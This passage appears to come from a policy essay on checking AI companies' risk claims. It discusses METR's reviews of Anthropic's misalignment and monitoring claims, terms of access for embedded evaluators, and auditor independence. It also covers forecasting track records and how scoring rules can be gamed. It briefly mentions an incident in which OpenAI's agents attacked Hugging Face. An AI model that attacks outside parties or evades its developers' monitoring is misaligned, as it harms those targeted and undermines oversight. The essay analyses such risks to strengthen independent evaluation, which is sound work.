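The method shares a weakness with Team B, because whoever writes the scenario chooses the conditions the policy is tested against. The AI Futures Project gives the example of making AI companies legally liable for harm. Liability achieves almost nothing in a story where one company is about to lose control of its AI while a Chinese rival is two months behind, but it might achieve a lot if the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The project acknowledges this weakness and warns that a detailed story can make its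 author overconfident. It suggests that outside reviewers look for gaps and that authors write several scenarios.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any new British policy so that officials can test different policies against the same five scenarios. This makes it harder for a policy's supporters to choose a future in which it works. Letting the policy's opponents add a scenario would make it harder still.

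### What could METR confirm?

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It relied on several linked claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to have seriously misbehaved without the company noticing, and that its monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm.

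On 20 October three METR researchers published an outside review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. A more capable model could therefore remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

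Jurkovic and colleagues could not confirm that Anthropic would have noticed a higher risk. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not investigate for themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

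In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on what Anthropic presented. It also found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI research by Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

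How strongly METR's agreement supports Anthropic's claim depends on how likely METR would have been to agree if Anthropic had been wrong. Suppose a company's claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer endorses 95% of correct claims. If the reviewer sees only the company's report and endorses 60% of wrong claims, an endorsement lowers the chance of error only to about 14%. If the reviewer has better access and endorses only 10% of wrong claims, an endorsement lowers it to less than 3%.

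### The terms of access

For years, companies usually let outsiders test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain work if companies accepted this argument, but the point about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

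In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's programme began in October with six METR staff (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI named four organisations in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

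| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company equipment, a workspace and employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions, which METR can disclose |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for six staff over four months, with limits on talking to employees | Two reports. OpenAI can't request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |
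| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run | Independent, with OpenAI's general rules on redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests for six weeks. OpenAI decides on requests for more | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
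| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also lets it keep a true and embarrassing remark out of a report if Apollo can't find other evidence.

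In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

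Even giving an evaluator wide access doesn't let the public check its conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment because the information could help rival developers. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

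Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Accountants, by contrast, have established rules for checking a company's books. She wants AI companies to publish more evidence so that researchers can develop such standards, instead of asking the public to rely on private judgement. Redactions slow that work even when the evaluator's conclusion is right.

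### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

An evaluator needs money and access, and a company that supplies either has some influence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve the staff. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

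*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it can't be. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke METR's access. The ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic, but nobody can tell from its published criticisms whether it softened or left out others.

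Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. But those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them for writing an unwelcome report. METR's best protection for now is probably publicity, because a company that expelled it would have to explain why.

A randomised trial in India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives some idea of how much it matters who pays auditors. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers changed this system for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors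 were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the new payments.

Governments could copy this for AI by charging developers a fee and having an independent body assign the evaluators. Repeating measurements would be harder, because few organisations can test the most advanced models and nobody can measure danger as reliably as a monitor measures pollution.

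*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes another economic argument for publicly funding AI tests. A question stops distinguishing between leading models once they can all answer it, so test designers must keep writing harder questions, which requires scarcer and more expensive experts. Everyone who relies on AI benefits from accurate tests, but the company that writes them earns only part of that benefit, so it spends too little on them.

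Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a test brings society benefits worth 20√*I* million dollars. Spending $100 million would give society its largest net gain, $100 million. A private company that receives 30% of the benefits would maximise its profit by spending $9 million, which would give society a net gain of $51 million.

Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend public or quasi-public investment, with secret questions but open procedures and independent governance. Some of their evidence comes from micro1, a platform that supplies the kind of expert labour this investment would pay for. They show why private companies might spend too little, but not that a government would spend the money well. CAISI is publicly funded, yet Commerce Secretary Lutnick used its DeepSeek tests to promote American AI.

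### Lessons from budget forecasts

Governments have long faced the same temptation when they forecast their budgets. A high growth forecast implies higher tax revenue, so ministers can promise to spend more and still appear to meet their targets. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts in 33 countries with actual outcomes.

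| Years ahead | Average overestimate of growth, in percentage points | Average overestimate of the budget balance, as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Some of this optimism may have been honest surprise at recessions. But governments subject to the euro area's deficit limit were even more optimistic than others, which suggests that the limit gave them a reason to be. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*, found the bias worst when a country's deficit was already above the limit of 3% of GDP. Such governments tended to forecast a rapid improvement that didn't come.

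Chile was an exception. Since 2000 it has asked independent experts to estimate the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, its main export. Frankel found that Chile's forecasts were not over-optimistic, even in booms. Frankel and Schreger also found less bias in euro countries where an independent institution produced budget forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) links such councils more generally to more accurate and less optimistic forecasts.

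These comparisons can't easily separate the effect of a council from the reasons a country created one. Suppose cautious governments overestimate their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP and reckless ones by 1%. If only cautious governments set up councils, countries with councils will have a bias 0.8 points smaller even if the councils do nothing. Governments may also create councils after a crisis, when voters and lenders have already become less tolerant of wishful forecasts. In 2013 the European Union required euro countries to have an independent body produce or endorse their economic forecasts. This left governments less choice, but it came just after the debt crisis, so it's still hard to tell how much of any later improvement the councils caused.

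American evidence is less encouraging. Krause and Douglas (2005) compared federal agencies with different degrees of political independence in *Institutional Design versus Reputational Effects on Bureaucratic Performance* and found little difference in the quality of their forecasts. Independent forecasters can also be wrong for years without political pressure. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity that didn't happen. A council might also lean towards pessimism, because people rarely blame a forecaster for a pleasant surprise. An AI evaluator could do the same if it expected more blame for missing a danger than for delaying a useful model.

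Outsiders can also absorb the bias of the people who inform them. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that forecasts by the European Commission and the OECD contained politically related errors similar to those in governments' own forecasts. They suggested that the two organisations relied partly on information from governments and couldn't fully separate useful inside knowledge from political optimism. AI evaluators are in a similar position when a company chooses which records they see, even if someone else pays their salaries.

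## Can forecasters and evaluators be judged by their record?

Economists compared official budget forecasts with actual results and found that the forecasts tended to be too optimistic. They didn't need to know who paid the forecasters or what ministers wanted to hear. If AI forecasters and evaluators had similar records, outsiders could check whether they tend to exaggerate or understate danger.

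### How to grade a probability

The Brier score is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some AI model will pass a certain exam this year. She scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if one does and 0.8² = 0.64 if none does. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every forecast.

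The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, provided her forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If she believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% would give her 0.30, and hedging to 50% would give 0.25.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she says they will, so that about 70% of the events she rates at 70% occur. Good calibration isn't enough to make her useful. If half of all new models pass an exam, a forecaster who says 50% for every model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which models will pass. Another forecaster might correctly say 90% for half of the models and 10% for the rest. She is just as well calibrated, but her average Brier score is 0.09 instead of 0.25 (lower is better).

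EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

### How have AI forecasts done?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the extinction estimates quoted earlier, brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Four of those 38 were about AI ability, and on all four both groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

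| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 2.3% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% forecast gets 0.84, which isn't much better.

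These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. The four AI results are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because unexpectedly fast improvement in language models probably explains all four, so they may reflect one mistaken belief rather than four separate errors.

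Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

The institute now runs a survey, LEAP, in which 339 experts make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In one of the first rounds, experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

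It happened in September 2026. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations in 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The experts' 60% isn't wrong, since 2026 comes before 2040, but shorter-range forecasts did badly. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve such a problem that year, as Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. (OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize, so a question about whether AI would win one could still be open.)

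*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared this and other forecasts with what happened. Todd sits on the panel and was grading his own forecasts as well as other people's. The time-horizon forecasts below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and use an 80% success rate instead of 50%.

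| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) and 3 (public) by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
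| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that AI company leaders, by contrast, were a little too optimistic, since things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the best score on a well-known coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

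Then the error reversed. In November, METR's evidence implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic about 1.7-fold, which would put events five months ahead of the story. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that three months earlier, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large. The 1.7-fold figure is itself an uncertain estimate, so nobody can score that forecast as cleanly as one about an exam.

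### What a good record can't tell a government

The 2022 tournament offers ministers little evidence on whether people who forecast well in the short run are right about catastrophe later. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants wasn't consistently more or less worried than the rest.

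Skill may not carry over from one part of AI forecasting to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote years before *AI 2027* and finds it mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, so a reputation built on predicting capabilities may become a weaker reason to trust a forecaster.

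Rare disasters provide too few outcomes to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Suppose there were many independent risks like this one, each with the same two forecasts and a true probability of 3%. About 700 of them would have to resolve before the experts' better Brier score was likely to stand out from chance. The logarithmic score, a proper rule that penalizes a near-zero forecast much more heavily when the event occurs, would still need about 400. There is only one such risk to score, its deadline is 2100, and if extinction occurs, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

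Some forecasters try to get around slow or vague outcomes by asking what a group of people will later believe. One LEAP question, for example, is about when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This avoids a long argument over whether a definition has been met, but it rewards people for predicting their colleagues' opinions, and the whole panel could be wrong. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a critic found an error in how it had framed a question of this type, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

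### Scoring a warning that people heed

Even an event that resolves tomorrow is hard to score if the forecast affects it. In the earlier example of a hospital that improves its defences when it hears a warning, announcing a probability *p* makes the true probability of a successful attack 0.6 − 0.5*p*. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

(0.6 − 0.5*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.4 + 0.5*p*)*p*² = 0.6 − 1.7*p* + 2*p*².

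| Announcement | True probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, the risk if nobody acts | 0.30 | 0.3000 |
| 0.40, the forecast that comes true | 0.40 | 0.2400 |
| 0.425, the forecast with the best score | 0.3875 | 0.2388 |

The forecaster who announces 60% protects the hospital best but gets the worst score of the three. The rule doesn't quite reward honesty either, because a forecaster scores best by announcing 42.5% when she expects the true figure to be 38.75%. A smaller risk is easier to forecast, so she can improve her score by exaggerating the risk a little and frightening the hospital into reducing it.

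The distortion can be much larger. If the true probability of a cyberattack is 0.2 − 0.5*p*, the accurate forecast is about 13%, but she gets the best expected score by announcing 22.5%, which lowers the risk to under 9%. The bank in the earlier example gives her an incentive to understate the risk instead. Its true chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.5*p*, and the accurate forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16. Announcing that the bank can't fail improves the expected score to 0.10, although the true risk is then 10%.

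This harms the public record more than it harms the hospital or the bank, since both end up safer. But if a risk is greater than 50%, the forecaster may gain from making the disaster more likely. Suppose the attack's probability is 0.95 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the forecast she announces. The accurate forecast is 63%, but she does best by announcing 60%, which makes the hospital slightly less careful.

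Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this problem is general. They also showed that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has only a limited influence on the outcome, an organiser can design a scoring rule that brings the best report as close as desired to the accurate one. They proved that no such rule exists in general for questions with more than two outcomes.

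The remedy requires very uneven rewards. In the hospital example, one such rule brings the best report within a percentage point of 40%, but the reward that depends on whether the attack succeeds must then be about 800 times as large for a forecast of 30% as for one of 50%. An organiser with a fixed budget would have to offer almost nothing for many forecasts.

Oesterheld and colleagues also considered a forecaster who treats people's reaction to her forecast as fixed and keeps adjusting the forecast until no change would improve her score. She ends up with an accurate forecast. But it is hard to ensure that she ignores her own influence, because a clever forecaster who cares about her score has an incentive to use it.

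### When the forecast decides what happens

The hospital's forecaster could avoid influencing her own forecast by giving two conditional forecasts: a 60% chance of a successful attack if the hospital does nothing, and a 10% chance if it replaces its old software. But the hospital will do only one of these, so only one forecast can be scored.

That gives experts a new way to mislead. Suppose an official has to choose between two safeguards for an AI model. An expert believes that safeguard A has a 60% chance of preventing serious misuse for a year and safeguard B has a 10% chance. The official will adopt whichever she rates higher and grade her forecast for it by the Brier score, where lower is better. If she is honest, the official picks A and her expected score is 0.24. If she says that A has only a 5% chance, the official picks B, and her honest 10% forecast for B earns an expected 0.09.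 Nobody tests her false forecast for A because A isn't adopted, so she gets a better score by steering the official to a safeguard she expects to fail.

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) showed that scoring rules that treat success and failure symmetrically, as the Brier score does, can't prevent this. It proposed rewarding success more. For example, the official could pay the expert 2*p* − *p*² if the chosen safeguard works and charge her *p*² if it fails, where *p* is the probability of success she forecast for that safeguard. An honest expert then expects to earn *p*², which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so she recommends A.

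Under this rule she still has no reason to be accurate about B, as long as she rates it below A. The rule also works only if she doesn't otherwise care which safeguard the official picks, which is rarely true of an AI company or a campaign group. And the official has to define success. If success means only "no misuse", the rule favours the strictest safeguard, however much harmless work it blocks.

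The remedy can fail when several experts trade in a market that pays each of them for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose the market correctly puts A at 60% but puts B at 40%, and a trader knows that B's true chance is 10%. If she corrects only B's forecast, the official picks A and she earns nothing. If she also lowers A's forecast to 5%, the official picks B and she profits from correcting B's forecast.

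Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) proved in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* that a market can restore the incentive to forecast honestly if the official gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides each score by that chance. If the official has a 1% chance of picking option B, a forecast about B counts 100 times as much when B is picked. On average, a trader then gains equally from correcting either forecast, and so no longer benefits from distorting one to get the other tested.

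This method requires the official to sometimes choose an option that looks worse. Chen and colleagues showed that this can't be avoided, and that doing it less often raises the maximum the official might have to pay out. A regulator can't release a model it believes could cause a catastrophe just to keep forecasters honest. But a company could reasonably choose at random between two filter settings that both seem safe.

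Random choice also solves a problem with interpreting conditional forecasts. Alexander points out that "if the Democrats win, will the economy do badly?" differs from asking whether their victory would harm the economy, because a bad economy may be why they win. Similarly, attacks might be more common after governments restrict models because governments restrict the dangerous ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study whether AI forecasters can tell these questions apart. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

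### What could people score now?

It is easiest to start by judging forecasters on near-term indicators. They can give probabilities for next year's benchmark scores, the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks or the computing power that companies buy, and anyone can compare their accuracy with that of a simple extension of the trend. Extending the trend did well in the 2022 tournament, so a forecaster who can't beat it has shown little skill, even if her model looks impressive.

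Conditional forecasts are closer to what governments need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey on catastrophes, cybercrime losses and government restrictions on AI models. Many of the questions specified a scenario for AI progress. Forecasters can be scored on their answers for the scenario closest to what happens, if someone decides beforehand what counts as close.

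The condition can also protect a forecast from being proved wrong. Since August the AI Futures Project's timelines have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This sensibly separates a technical forecast from a political one. But if governments or companies slow AI down, as the project wants, the assumption won't hold and the forecasts can't be scored. The project should say in advance how large a slowdown would void them, and whether a delay like Anthropic's six weeks is enough.

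Predictions of test results would produce a record much faster. Before the hacking trial in the draft registration above, the company and an outside critic could each give probabilities for a pass, a fail and an unclear result. With three outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three.

| | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Score if the model passes | Score if the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
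| Company's forecast | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.065 | 1.365 |
| Critic's forecast | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

After a few dozen such tests, it would be fairly clear whether the company was too confident that its models would pass or the critic was too confident that they would fail. The people who run the tests shouldn't make predictions, because they could improve their scores by steering the results towards their predictions.

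Evaluators also make claims about danger that others could check later, but most are too vague to score. Anthropic wrote that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make weapons, which could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. A better statement would give, for example, a 30% chance that a larger trial would find an uplift of at least 15 percentage points. Officials who call a model a threat to national security could also give a probability for a result that others can check.

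Without deliberate checks, underestimates of a model's abilities would be easier to expose from the public record than overestimates of its danger. One demonstration can refute the claim that a model lacks an ability, as happened when researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo better supporting software. Almost nothing can refute the claim that a model might be dangerous, particularly if a company then withholds it. An evaluator who wants to avoid embarrassment therefore has a reason to flag too many models. But if a flagged model does no harm because its safeguards worked, critics may unfairly accuse the evaluator of raising a false alarm.

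A version of Chen and colleagues' remedy could correct for this without releasing any models, because an official can choose models at random for a second test instead. Suppose an evaluator has judged 100 models, passing 80 and flagging 20. An independent laboratory picks ten from each group at random and tests them much more thoroughly under secure conditions. It finds one dangerous model among the ten that passed and five among the ten that were flagged. Applying those rates to the full groups suggests that eight of the 80 passed models and ten of the 20 flagged models are dangerous. The evaluator would then have missed eight of 18 dangerous models and wrongly flagged ten of 82 safe ones. The method estimates both kinds of error, though samples this small give only rough estimates and the second laboratory can make mistakes too.

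### What can a scorecard hide?

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September, five had been settled and only one of them had come true. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This record suggests that people exaggerate AI progress, whereas Todd's suggests that almost everyone underestimates it. Both can be accurate about the forecasts they cover, since loud predictions tend to be bold.

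Hits and misses are also hard to interpret without knowing the probabilities forecasters gave. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. That would be a good record for a forecaster who had given each prediction a 50% chance, but a poor one for a forecaster who had given each 90%. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judges three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions to be on track, one wrong and four still open or too early to grade. It also states what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the grading easier to challenge.

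A forecaster's record also depends on how its predictions are averaged and which ones are counted. In February the AI Futures Project could have reported progress at anywhere from 58% to 84% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The higher figures came from weighting all 15 predictions equally, but seven of them were about computing power, so the project averaged within categories first. For the August update it dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the coding score it had missed by more than ten points. It disclosed both choices and had reasons for them. A less open forecaster could adjust such choices without disclosing them until its record looked the way it wanted.

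Scorecards can also leave out the forecasters who failed. If 1,000 people guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. A ministry or company that looks for an adviser afterwards can probably find somebody with an excellent record who also supports what it wants to do.

Organisers can prevent most of this by publishing all questions and participants beforehand, scoring every forecast, and including a simple trend for comparison. The choice of questions can still favour some forecasters. Over the past two years, questions about benchmark scores would have favoured people who expected fast progress, while questions about employment and economic growth would have favoured people who expected little to change.
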